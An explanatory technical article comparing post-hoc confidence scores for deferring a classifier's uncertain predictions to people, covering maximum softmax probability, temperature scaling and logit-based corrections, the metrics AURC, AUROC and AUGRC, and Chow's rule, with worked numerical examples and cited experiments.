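# Post-hoc confidence scores for deferral: maximum softmax probability, Monte Carlo dropout and vector scaling compared

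## How a trained classifier decides when to defer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one class from a fixed list. Deferral means acting on only some of a classifier's predictions and handing the other cases to a person or a second system. Researchers also call it selective classification, abstention or classification with a reject option. The idea predates deep learning. In 1970, C. K. Chow published the rule for deferral that works best under idealised conditions.

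Deferral depends on a confidence score, a number for each prediction that should be high when the classifier is right and low when it is wrong. Three methods can produce this score for a neural network that is already trained. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the network's largest output probability. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with random units switched off and compares the outputs. Vector scaling rescales the outputs class by class before taking the largest.

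*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) is a typical case from medical imaging. Its retrospective evaluation sent the images with the highest uncertainty to radiologists for separate review and did not count them as diagnosed or correctly classified. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies the same scheme to cervical smears, with the largest class probability as the score.

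### From logits to a decision

For each input the network outputs one raw number per class. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the class with the largest value, and MSP is that value, 0.84. Suppose the operator has set a threshold of 0.8. The system then acts on this prediction, but it defers a case with logits of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, whose largest softmax value is only 0.55.

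The classifier does not determine what happens to a deferred case. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, suggest treating the case as if nobody had deployed the model, so that a specialist or the older system handles it. "Learning to defer", a more ambitious approach that Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) survey in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, also models how well the human expert would do on each case. A plain confidence score only ranks the classifier's own predictions and does not account for the expert's mistakes, such as a radiologist's errors on deferred scans.

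A post-hoc score is one that a developer adds without changing the network's weights. The developer may still fit a few numbers on held-out data, which are labelled examples not used in training. Cattelan and Silva set aside 5,000 images for this from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested on another 45,000. A score that needs extra passes through the network is also post-hoc, although each prediction then takes more computation. Retraining the network is not post-hoc, and neither is adding a reject head, an extra output trained to flag cases to refuse. Training a separate model to predict the network's mistakes from its internal features is a borderline case. Cattelan and Silva class it as post-hoc but warn that training the extra model can be demanding.

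### Coverage, risk and the curve between them

Take ten test cases, sort them by confidence, and suppose the classifier is wrong at ranks 4, 8 and 10.

| Rank | Confidence | Prediction | Error rate down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | right | 0% |
| 4 | 0.95 | wrong | 25% |
| 5 | 0.92 | right | 20% |
| 6 | 0.88 | right | 17% |
| 7 | 0.82 | right | 14% |
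| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 25% |
| 9 | 0.60 | right | 22% |
| 10 | 0.50 | wrong | 30% |

Coverage is the share of cases the system keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A threshold of 0.9 keeps the first five of the ten cases, one of which is misclassified, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. Without deferral, the risk is 30%, the classifier's ordinary error rate.

Plotting selective risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Risk does not always fall as the system defers more. In the table it is 14% with seven cases kept and 25% with four, because the confident mistake at rank 4 is first one of seven cases and then one of four. Larger test sets give smoother curves. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the curve for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small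 images in 100 classes. The network's risk was about 29% at full coverage and about 6% when it kept only the more confident half of its predictions.

An operator who knows the required accuracy can use the curve to find the largest coverage at which the kept cases still meet it. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, regard this coverage as the natural measure when there is such a requirement. In the example, a requirement of 80% accuracy lets the system keep seven of the ten cases. A requirement of 90% lets it keep only three, because every larger set includes the mistake at rank 4 and falls below 90%.

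Where no requirement exists, researchers compress the curve into a single number. Geifman and colleagues used the area under it, AURC, which for N test cases is the average of the N selective risks:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

The last column of the table averages to 0.153, which is the AURC. Lower is better, but the figure is hard to interpret alone because it depends heavily on how often the classifier errs. The best possible ordering, known only in hindsight, would put the three mistakes at ranks 8, 9 and 10 and give an AURC of 0.065. Geifman and colleagues subtract this value from the actual AURC and call the difference, here 0.088, the excess AURC.

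The subtraction does not remove the dependence on accuracy, as Galil and colleagues showed. Cattelan and Silva therefore add a second reference point. A random ordering has an expected AURC equal to the classifier's error rate, 0.30 in the example, and they divide the excess by the distance between random and ideal:

NAURC = (AURC − ideal AURC) / (error rate − ideal AURC) = 0.088 / 0.235 ≈ 0.38

A perfect ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1. This normalization is needed because AURC also depends on the classifier's error rate. An AURC of 0.05 can come from a worthless confidence score on a classifier that errs 5% of the time or, on a large test set, from a perfect confidence score on one that errs 30% of the time.

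AUROC for errors is computed from pairs of predictions rather than from the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Seven correct predictions and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. Three correct predictions rank above the mistake at rank 4, six above the one at rank 8 and seven above the one at rank 10, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. Random confidence scores would give 0.5 on average.

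### Why AURC and AUROC can disagree

Suppose the classifier also gets the prediction at rank 9 wrong. The system is now worse, and AURC rises from 0.153 to 0.174. But AUROC improves from 0.76 to 0.88, because the new mistake is near the bottom of the ranking, where mistakes should be, which makes right and wrong predictions easier to tell apart.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, produced the same effect with a real network. They took a 100-layer image classifier with 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and turned its 300 least confident correct predictions into errors. Accuracy fell to 92.3% and AURC worsened from 0.438 to 0.605 on their scale, but AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1%. They concluded that AUROC is fair only for comparing systems that make the same predictions. Galil and colleagues conclude nearly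 the opposite. They favour AUROC because it largely cancels differences in accuracy, which matters when comparing 523 networks of very uneven quality.

AUROC and AURC are both sound measures, for different purposes. AUROC measures how well the confidence score separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, while AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy. This matters for post-hoc methods because Monte Carlo dropout and vector scaling can both change the predicted class. Either method may therefore improve AURC by making predictions more accurate, without better identifying which ones are likely to be wrong.

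AURC and AUROC can also disagree about two systems with equal accuracy, but only if the systems' curves cross. Ding and colleagues proved that, at equal accuracy, one system has the better risk-coverage curve at every point exactly when it also has the better ROC curve (the curve behind AUROC) at every point. In the example, moving the three mistakes to ranks 6, 7 and 8 lowers selective risk at half coverage from 20% to zero but raises it at 80% coverage from 25% to 37.5%. AURC improves to 0.146, while AUROC worsens to 15/21, or 0.71.

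AURC gives more weight to mistakes made with higher confidence. When N predictions are ranked from most to least confident, swapping a mistake at rank t + 1 with a correct prediction at rank t adds 1/(N × t) to AURC. With ten cases, moving a mistake from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.1, and moving it from rank 10 to rank 9 adds 0.011. Every such swap lowers AUROC by the same amount. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the weights for an unlimited supply of data. A mistake more confident than a share G of all predictions gets weight −ln(1 − G), which is 0.69 at the median and 4.6 at the 99th percentile. The average weight is one, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with more weight on confident mistakes and less on unconfident ones.

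Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive. Their argument starts from what selective risk measures, namely the chance of error given that the system has already accepted a case. That is the right thing to tell a patient whose scan the system has accepted. They hold that it is the wrong thing to average over all thresholds, because it disregards the cases that the system turned away. They replace it with generalised risk, the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. At half coverage in the example that is one case in ten, or 10%, instead of one in five. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, has a simple form, with a for accuracy:

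AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Lower is again better, and the three orderings compare as follows.

| Mistakes at ranks | Accuracy | AURC | NAURC | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 10 | 70% | 0.153 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.095 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 70% | 0.146 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.105 |
| 4, 8, 9, 10 | 60% | 0.174 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.110 |

The choice of measure affects how confidence scores rank on real data. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, AURC ranked a Monte Carlo dropout score above a rival trained to abstain on doubtful cases, although the rival had higher accuracy and better ordering. The rival ranked lower because of a few very confident mistakes. Four of its 446 errors produced the peaks in its curve below 27% coverage. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous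 or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure flaws in the test set.

This is a strong case against AURC as a general-purpose ranking, but its weighting suits some operators. An operator who will act on only the most confident half of cases encounters exactly those confident errors, so for that operator the ordering with mistakes at ranks 6, 7 and 8 is the best in the table. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that when two scores share the same predictions, accuracy is a constant in the AUGRC formula, so AUGRC ranks the scores exactly as AUROC does. AUGRC therefore adds something new only when accuracy changes. No measure built on counting mistakes distinguishes minor ones from serious ones, and *UtilityBench* (2026) proves this limit for AURC.

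Published values also depend on how they are calculated. Joining the points of the generalised curve with straight lines gives the 0.095 in the table, while adding up rectangles gives 0.110. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) warns that this difference can reverse a comparison. The Pap smear study integrates AURC with trapezoids and divides by the width of a grid that starts at 1/N, whereas *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, takes the plain average and treats tied scores as randomly ordered. Sample size also matters. With a 30% error rate, the ideal AURC is 0.065 for ten cases and about 0.050 for a very large test set. Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they were calculated the same way.

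### Chow's rule

The measures grade an ordering without explaining why a class probability should be a good way to produce one. Chow's rule supplies the reason. Suppose the true probability p(k|x) of each class k, given the input x, were available. Let a wrong prediction cost 1, a right one nothing, and a deferral some amount d between 0 and 1. (Unequal costs for different errors complicate the choice of threshold.)

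For a given input, predicting class k costs 1 − p(k|x) on average, which is smallest for the most probable class. If the system acts at all, it should therefore predict that class, at an expected cost of 1 − max p. Deferring costs d. Acting is cheaper when 1 − max p < d, or equivalently when

max p > 1 − d

and deferring is cheaper when the inequality runs the other way. The total expected cost is an average over inputs, and the decision on one input leaves the cost of every other unchanged, so taking the cheaper option each time minimises the total. If a deferral costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.8.

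Few hospitals could say how many deferrals are as bad as one misdiagnosis. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) therefore analyses two other goals, which are to keep as many cases as possible without exceeding a given selective risk, or to minimise selective risk while keeping at least a given share of cases. It proves that both lead to the same kind of rule, which keeps the cases with the lowest chance of error, and that only the threshold differs. To see why for a fixed share, suppose the system keeps a case with a 30% chance of error and defers one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two lowers the risk without changing coverage, and no such swap remains once the system keeps the cases with the lowest chance of error. Cases exactly at the threshold may need to be kept or deferred at random to meet the target exactly.

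A score therefore need not be a probability. Any number that ranks inputs by their true chance of error will work, once the operator adjusts the threshold to suit it. Franc and colleagues call such a number a proper uncertainty score. Even when the cost d fixes the threshold in advance, an estimated probability only has to fall on the correct side of it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that in the two-class problem with d at 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both exceed 0.8.

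MSP is Chow's rule with the network's softmax output in place of the true probabilities. If the two match, MSP is optimal when all errors are equally serious. If they don't match, the theory gives no guarantee. Even perfect probabilities would not bring NAURC to zero. Among a hundred cases that each have a true 80% chance of being right, about twenty will turn out wrong, and no score can identify those twenty in advance. The hindsight ordering that NAURC uses as its ideal still places them last. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) lists this irreducible noise as one of five sources of the gap between real systems and the ideal. The others are a classifier too weak for the task, poor ordering, small samples, and practical problems such as imperfect training or a change in the data.

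### Calibration and ordering

A score is calibrated if its values match the facts: of all predictions made at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, ECE. The analyst sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, often 15 of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin B, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

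ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |accuracy(B) − average confidence(B)|

Two bins are enough for the ten predictions. The seven predictions with confidence above 0.75 have an average confidence of 0.93 and an accuracy of 0.86. The three below have an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.33. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins, so the classifier is overconfident, with a weighted gap of 0.131.

Squaring every confidence changes the top value to 0.98 and the bottom one to 0.25, and with the same two bins ECE falls by half, to 0.063. The ranking does not change, so AURC and AUROC stay the same, and a threshold of 0.81 keeps the same five cases that 0.9 kept before, with the same coverage and selective risk. Calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy, but deferral at a chosen coverage needs only an ordering that puts the errors last. In a network with many classes, the calibration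 methods practitioners use can do more than apply one increasing function to every confidence, so experiments are needed to show whether they also improve the ordering.

A confidence score can be well calibrated but fail to separate correct predictions from wrong ones, or the reverse. Ding and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right half the time and assigns a confidence of 0.5 to every prediction. It is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deferral because it is the same for every prediction. If a classifier instead assigns 1.0 to every correct prediction and 0.9 to every wrong one, deferring all predictions below a threshold between the two values removes every error, even though the score is poorly calibrated because predictions scored 0.9 are never correct.

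Galil and colleagues illustrate the choice with two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. Model A has an ECE of zero and a much better AURC, 0.05 against roughly 0.23 for model B. But an investor who acts only when model B reports 0.6 never loses, which is why model B has the better AUROC (1.0 against 0.5) and NAURC (0 against 1). Model A is still the better choice for an investor who must trade every day and can tolerate one loss in twenty.

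A classifier with a low ECE can also be poorly calibrated near the confidence level where an operator might set the threshold. In the CIFAR-10 network that Ding and colleagues examined, confidence and accuracy differed by only about two percentage points in the 0.9 to 1.0 bin, because most of its predictions lay above 0.98. Between 0.90 and 0.91, the network was right only half the time. An operator who relied on the bin's average and set the threshold at 0.9 would have kept those predictions.

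## The case for maximum softmax probability

When the largest logit belongs to class ŷ, the score is

MSP = exp(z_ŷ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(z_ŷ − zⱼ)))

where the last sum runs over the classes other than ŷ. The second form makes it clear that MSP depends only on the gaps between the winning logit and the others. For logits of 4, 2 and 1 the gaps are 2 and 3, so the score is 1/(1 + 0.135 + 0.050), or 0.84.

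Maximum softmax probability (MSP) requires almost no extra computation and no second pass, because the network already computes the logits to classify. MSP has no parameters to fit, so all the held-out examples can be used to choose a threshold and test the result. It also leaves every prediction unchanged, so the accuracy that the developers measured before adding deferral still applies at full coverage.

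In theory, too, MSP has a strong claim, since thresholding it is Chow's rule whenever the softmax outputs equal the true class probabilities.

### Why training favours it

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood of the correct labels. For an example with label y, this loss is −log p_y. Suppose that 80% of inputs of a certain kind belong to class A and 20% to class B. A network that gives A the probability p has an average loss of

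L(p) = −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

The cross-entropy loss is 0.59 at p = 0.6, 0.50 at p = 0.8 and 0.93 at p = 0.99. It is lowest at exactly p = 0.8, the true probability. Accuracy is 80% in all three cases, so training on accuracy alone would not favor any of these values over the others.

The same holds for any number of classes. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit k is pₖ − 1 if k is the correct class and pₖ otherwise. Averaged over an input's possible labels, this is pₖ minus the true probability of class k, which is zero only when the two are equal.

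The argument assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. A real training set usually contains each image once, with one label, so the loss on that image is lowest when the network gives that label a probability of 1. Once a large network classifies all its training images correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by enlarging its logits. This also pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1 on new images, including those it misclassifies. The inflation does little harm to deferral unless it raises the scores of some wrong predictions more than those of right ones, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

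### From postal codes to a standard baseline

Engineers used network outputs to reject doubtful cases before softmax outputs were common. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a network that read digits from US postal codes. It had ten outputs, trained towards +1 for the correct digit and −1 for the others. The system accepted a digit only if the highest output was above one threshold, the second highest was below another, and the gap between them was above a third. Rejecting 5.7% of the test digits reduced the error rate from 3.4% to 1%. On handwritten digits alone, reaching 1% required rejecting 9%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the team chose its thresholds on the test set.

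Such outputs are not probabilities, since they need not be positive or sum to one. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun proposed converting them with statistics from a calibration set, separate from the training and test data. After some rough approximations, their formula became a softmax with a different multiplier for each class, which resembles the later method of vector scaling.

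*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made MSP the standard point of comparison. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers on images and text, split each test set into correct and incorrect predictions, and measured how well MSP separated the two groups.

| Test data | Task | Error rate | AUROC for errors | Mean MSP of wrong predictions |
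|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | images, 10 classes | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | images, 100 classes | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| IMDB | positive or negative film reviews | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Wall Street Journal | parts of speech | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Twitter | parts of speech | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The digit classifier gave its mistakes an average confidence of 0.86, but its correct predictions nearly always scored higher still.

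A classifier with an AUROC of 0.97 can still defer many cases it got right. Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured precision, the share of flagged cases that are wrong. On MNIST it averaged 48% over thresholds that catch anything from a few errors to all of them, far above the 1.7% that random flagging would give. About half of the digits sent to a person would still have been classified correctly.

Hendrycks and Gimpel expected future methods to outperform their baseline, maximum softmax probability. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called it "nontrivial to surpass" in a discussion of the related task of detecting inputs unlike the training data.

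### Networks trained to reject

MSP uses a network that was not trained for deferral, so one would expect a network with a built-in reject mechanism to do better. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng, Ahmed et al., 2023) tested three such designs. SelectiveNet has a separate output, the selection head, which learns to give low values to examples with a high training loss. Deep Gamblers adds a class for abstention. Self-Adaptive Training also has an abstention class, and gradually replaces the training labels with a blend of labels and the network's own predictions.

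Feng and colleagues trained each design as its inventors intended, then ignored its reject mechanism and ranked the same network's predictions by MSP. For the two designs with an abstention class, they computed the softmax over the original classes only. The table shows selective risk on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last row is for an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy.

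| Training method | Own mechanism, 80% coverage | MSP, 80% coverage | Own mechanism, 50% coverage | MSP, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 6.00% | 4.47% | 1.05% | 0.85% |
| Deep Gamblers | 5.21% | 4.52% | 1.55% | 1.31% |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 5.20% | 4.46% | 1.18% | 0.88% |
| Ordinary classifier | – | 4.99% | – | 1.08% |

At 80% coverage, switching to MSP removed about a quarter of SelectiveNet's errors and about a seventh of the errors of the other two. The ordinary classifier with MSP also beat all three designs with their own reject mechanisms at that coverage, though not at every coverage level. The special training raised accuracy at full coverage from 85.7% to between 86.2% and 86.5%. Feng and colleagues concluded that the designs had succeeded because they produced better classifiers, and that their reject mechanisms limited their performance.

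The gain varied by dataset. For Self-Adaptive Training at 80% coverage, MSP lowered the error from 7.99% to 6.57% on Food101, a set of food photographs, but only from 26.86% to 26.39% on Stanford Cars, a car model identification task. On CIFAR-10 there was no clear gain. Deep Gamblers' own mechanism did slightly better there at most coverages, but at 70% coverage the two methods differed by only about nine errors in 7,000 images (roughly 21 versus 30). The paper's headline improvement of up to 80% also includes the effect of a change to the training loss, so it should not be credited to MSP alone.

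MSP also cannot compensate for a failed classifier. When Feng and colleagues trained SelectiveNet for 10% coverage, it learned to ignore most of its training examples, and its error on the cases it kept was 99% with either score.

A selection head has its own parameters, which may fit the training data but fail on new images. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more specific explanation in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*. Late in training, a network may classify nearly every training example correctly with a low loss, which leaves the selection head few difficult examples to learn from.

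Their experiments mostly confirm the earlier result. On CIFAR-100 at 50% coverage, MSP reduced SelectiveNet's error from 10.4% to 4.2% and Deep Gamblers' from 13.5% to 4.4%. For SelectiveNet, however, MSP made little difference on Stanford Cars, and on ImageNet-100 at 70% coverage the error rose slightly, from 8.27% to 8.45%.

Mishra and colleagues also trained a selection head to imitate MSP. They added a penalty to SelectiveNet's loss, where g(x) is the head's output and γ a chosen exponent:

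penalty = μ × (g(x) − MSP(x)^γ)²

with μ setting its weight. On ImageNet-100 the new head beat the MSP of its own network at every coverage from 20% to 90%. At 50% coverage its error was 3.25%, against 5.60% for MSP. Part of that gap arose because the new training had worsened MSP, but the head also beat the 4.51% that MSP achieved on an ordinary SelectiveNet. The advantage did not carry over to the other datasets. On Stanford Cars the two scores were close, and on CIFAR-100 MSP was usually better.

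These results weaken the general claim that a confidence score should always come from the classifier's own outputs. But the new head requires retraining, so it isn't a better option for a classifier that is already finished. If a deployed system already has a reject mechanism, comparing it with MSP on held-out data takes little effort and is often worthwhile.

### Accurate networks that rank their errors badly

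The experiments on trained reject mechanisms used a small number of network types. The main evidence against relying on MSP without testing it first is a survey by Galil and colleagues, who applied it to 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public repositories. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. At 0.77, the wrong prediction gets the higher score in 23 of every 100 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction.

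EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large and accurate image network, had the lowest value. Its accuracy on the kept cases could not exceed 95% at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer with lower overall accuracy, exceeded 95% at all coverages below one half. Cattelan and Silva's risk-coverage curve for EfficientNet-V2-XL shows that at low coverage its risk rises as the system defers more, because errors are unusually common among its most confident predictions.

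In Hendrycks and Gimpel's image experiments, AUROC was higher for the more accurate classifiers, but across the 523 networks the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only 0.03. Within some families of similar networks the correlation was strong, though its sign varied. It was 0.84 among 31 vision transformers and −0.70 among 15 EfficientNet-V2 networks. An accurate network can order its errors well, as the network with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate. But a developer who picks the most accurate network available cannot assume that its MSP will do so.

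Training methods explain some of the variation. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed in only one aspect of their training, and found that distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce another's outputs, almost always raised AUROC. The performance of the best vision transformers remains unexplained. Other training recipes for similar transformers gave ordinary results, and neither the amount of data nor the use of altered training images accounted for the difference. All the successful recipes used batches of 4,096 images and the others used 2,048 or fewer, but Galil and colleagues doubted that this could explain so large a gap.

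A low AUROC may occur because the logits lack the information needed to identify errors or because MSP uses that information poorly. Cattelan and Silva obtained a normal risk-coverage curve from EfficientNet-V2-XL's logits with a simple correction, so MSP was the cause for that model. The survey is therefore evidence against uncorrected MSP more than against logits as a source of confidence.

Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one person's data, can also weaken MSP. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with 1,000 points from one class and a single distant point from another. All the private models misclassified the distant point, and those with stronger privacy did so more confidently. Stronger privacy therefore makes a threshold on MSP less likely to defer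 that point, even though overall accuracy is the same. The example is artificial, but the mechanism matters for rare cases, which are often the ones an operator would most want a person to see.

### What MSP leaves out

Two predictions can have the same MSP but distribute the remaining probability differently. Suppose a network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.6 in both. In the first, the remaining 0.4 goes to one other class, and in the second it is spread evenly over 100 other classes. The softmax margin, which is the largest probability minus the second largest, is 0.20 in the first case and 0.596 in the second, so the second prediction is safer by this measure. Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 0.67 in the first case and 2.52 in the second, so the second prediction is riskier by entropy.

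If the probabilities are accurate, both predictions have a 40% chance of being wrong, so they should get the same score, as they do under MSP. The spread can help only if the probabilities are inaccurate in a way that it reveals. Entropy also measures a slightly different quantity from MSP. If the probabilities are correct, entropy is the expected log loss, whereas 1 − MSP is the expected error rate, which is what selective risk measures. When Feng and colleagues compared the two on an ordinary ImageNet-100 classifier at 80% coverage, the error was 4.99% with MSP and 5.34% with entropy. On CIFAR-10 they found no meaningful difference. With only two classes, one probability determines the other, so all these scores give the same ordering.

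MSP also discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 14, 12 and 11 give the same MSP as 4, 2 and 1, which is 0.84, because the gaps between them are equal. The largest logit, which some researchers use as a confidence score, would be 14 in the first case and 4 in the second. MSP does depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling 4, 2 and 1 to 8, 4 and 2 raises it from 0.84 to 0.98 without changing the order of the classes or the proportions between the gaps. If a network produces more widely spread logits for some images for reasons unrelated to whether it is right, MSP will rank those images too high.

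As the gap between the winning logit and its nearest rival grows, MSP approaches 1, and a computer can store only a limited number of values just below 1. MSP rounds to exactly 1 when the gap exceeds about 17 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, or about 8 in the 16-bit format that many systems use to save time and memory. Predictions with gaps of 20 and 40 therefore receive identical scores in either format.

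No threshold can separate tied cases. If 30% of predictions have confidence scores that round to 1, and 1% of those are wrong, the operator has to keep or defer the whole group, or choose among its members at random. Raising the threshold cannot bring the error rate below 1%. Ties also affect evaluation, so Galil and colleagues define ranking quality by strict inequality. Counting ties as successes would give a perfect result to a score that is the same for every input.

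These ties come from rounding, so a developer can avoid them without changing the method. Adding up the probabilities of the other classes gives 1 − MSP directly, and computers store very small numbers much more finely than numbers close to 1. Ranking predictions by that sum, smallest first, gives the order MSP would produce with exact arithmetic.

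## The case for a one-number correction of the logits

Tuning one number was enough to repair the confidence score of EfficientNet-V2-XL, and Cattelan and Silva found that the same correction helps most of the image classifiers they tested. They think the softmax often slightly distorts the information in good logits, and that a developer should correct this before trying anything more elaborate. The correction needs no extra pass through the network and doesn't change any predicted class. Temperature scaling is the best known of its several forms.

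### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. The method began as a way to improve calibration. In that form, which *probly* (2026) sets out, the developer picks the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the correct labels on held-out data:

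T(likelihood) = the T that minimises −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, T)

Cattelan and Silva tune T for deferral directly:

T(AURC) = the T that minimises AURC when maxₖ pₖ(T) ranks the held-out predictions

AURC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it changes in jumps as T varies, and gradient methods can't be used to tune T. Cattelan and Silva instead tried every value from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01. The best temperatures for deferral were usually below 1.

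Dividing all logits by one number can change which cases a system defers. It preserves the order of the classes within each case but can change the ranking of cases by confidence, as two inputs to a three-class network show.

| Logits | Gap between top two | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −10 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The first input has one class close behind the top class, and the second has two classes further behind. A system that can keep only one input keeps the first at T = 1 and the second at T = 0.5. The order flips at about T = 0.72.

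With two classes this cannot happen. The formula then reduces to

MSP(T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

where z₁ is the larger logit. Whatever the temperature, a case with a larger gap gets a higher score, so every T produces the same ordering and the same risk-coverage curve. A developer with a two-class network can use temperature scaling to improve calibration but not to improve deferral at a given coverage.

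### How the corrections discount unlikely classes

Number the logits of an input from largest to smallest. Some rearrangement of the softmax shows that temperature-scaled MSP ranks cases in exactly the same order as

(z₁ − z₂) − T × log(1 + Σ exp(−(z₂ − zⱼ)/T))

where the sum runs over the third class and below. The first part is the logit margin, the winner's lead over the runner-up. The second part is a penalty for any further rivals. In the example, the second input has a margin of 1.5 and a penalty of T × log 2. At T = 1 the penalty is 0.69, which leaves 0.81, less than the first input's 1. At T = 0.5 it is 0.35, which leaves 1.15.

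With 1,000 classes, the penalty can reach 6.9 at T = 1, which is easily enough to outweigh the margin, but it can't exceed 0.69 at T = 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the penalty, leaving only the margin.

The logit margin can therefore serve as a score by itself, with nothing to tune. As *One Score, Two Decisions* points out, it equals T times the log-odds of the leading class against the runner-up, so the softmax denominator cancels, along with any offset common to all the logits. Changing the temperature multiplies every case's margin by the same factor, so the ranking of cases stays the same. The largest logit, however, changes with a common offset. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) accordingly rejects a single raw logit as a sensible confidence score when there are many classes.

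Cattelan and Silva make the largest logit usable by first removing each input's own offset and scale. They subtract the mean μ of the input's logits and divide by a p-norm:

score = (z₁ − μ) / (Σⱼ |zⱼ − μ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With cⱼ for the centred logits zⱼ − μ, and c₁ positive, this is the same as

score = 1 / (1 + Σ |cⱼ/c₁|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where the sum leaves out the winner. At p = 5, a class whose centred logit is 90% of the winner's adds 0.59 to the sum, while one at 10% adds 0.00001. A large p thus discards the unlikely classes because high powers of small fractions all but vanish. The p-norm is also a close relative of temperature scaling. Temperature-scaled MSP gives the same ordering as an uncentred p-norm score with p = 1/T, computed on the exponentials of the logits instead of the logits themselves. A temperature of 0.2 corresponds to p = 5.

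Three inputs to an imaginary network with 1,000 classes show that leaving out the exponential matters. For each input, the network produces two large logits that differ by 2, and the other 998 logits share a value just below zero, so that the mean is zero.

| Top two logits | MSP, T = 1 | MSP, T = 0.5 | Logit margin | p-norm score, p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 0.28 | 0.976 | 2 | 0.976 |
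| 10, 8 | 0.85 | 0.982 | 2 | 0.945 |
| 14, 12 | 0.88 | 0.982 | 2 | 0.927 |

The first input has a low MSP because the total probability of its 998 unlikely classes is 18 times that of the runner-up. Halving the temperature removes nearly all of the difference between the three inputs, and using the margin removes it completely. The p-norm score reverses the order because, for large p, it depends mainly on the ratio of the top two centred logits, and 4/6 is smaller than 12/14. The reversal is useful if very high logits tend to accompany mistakes, which can only be determined from data.

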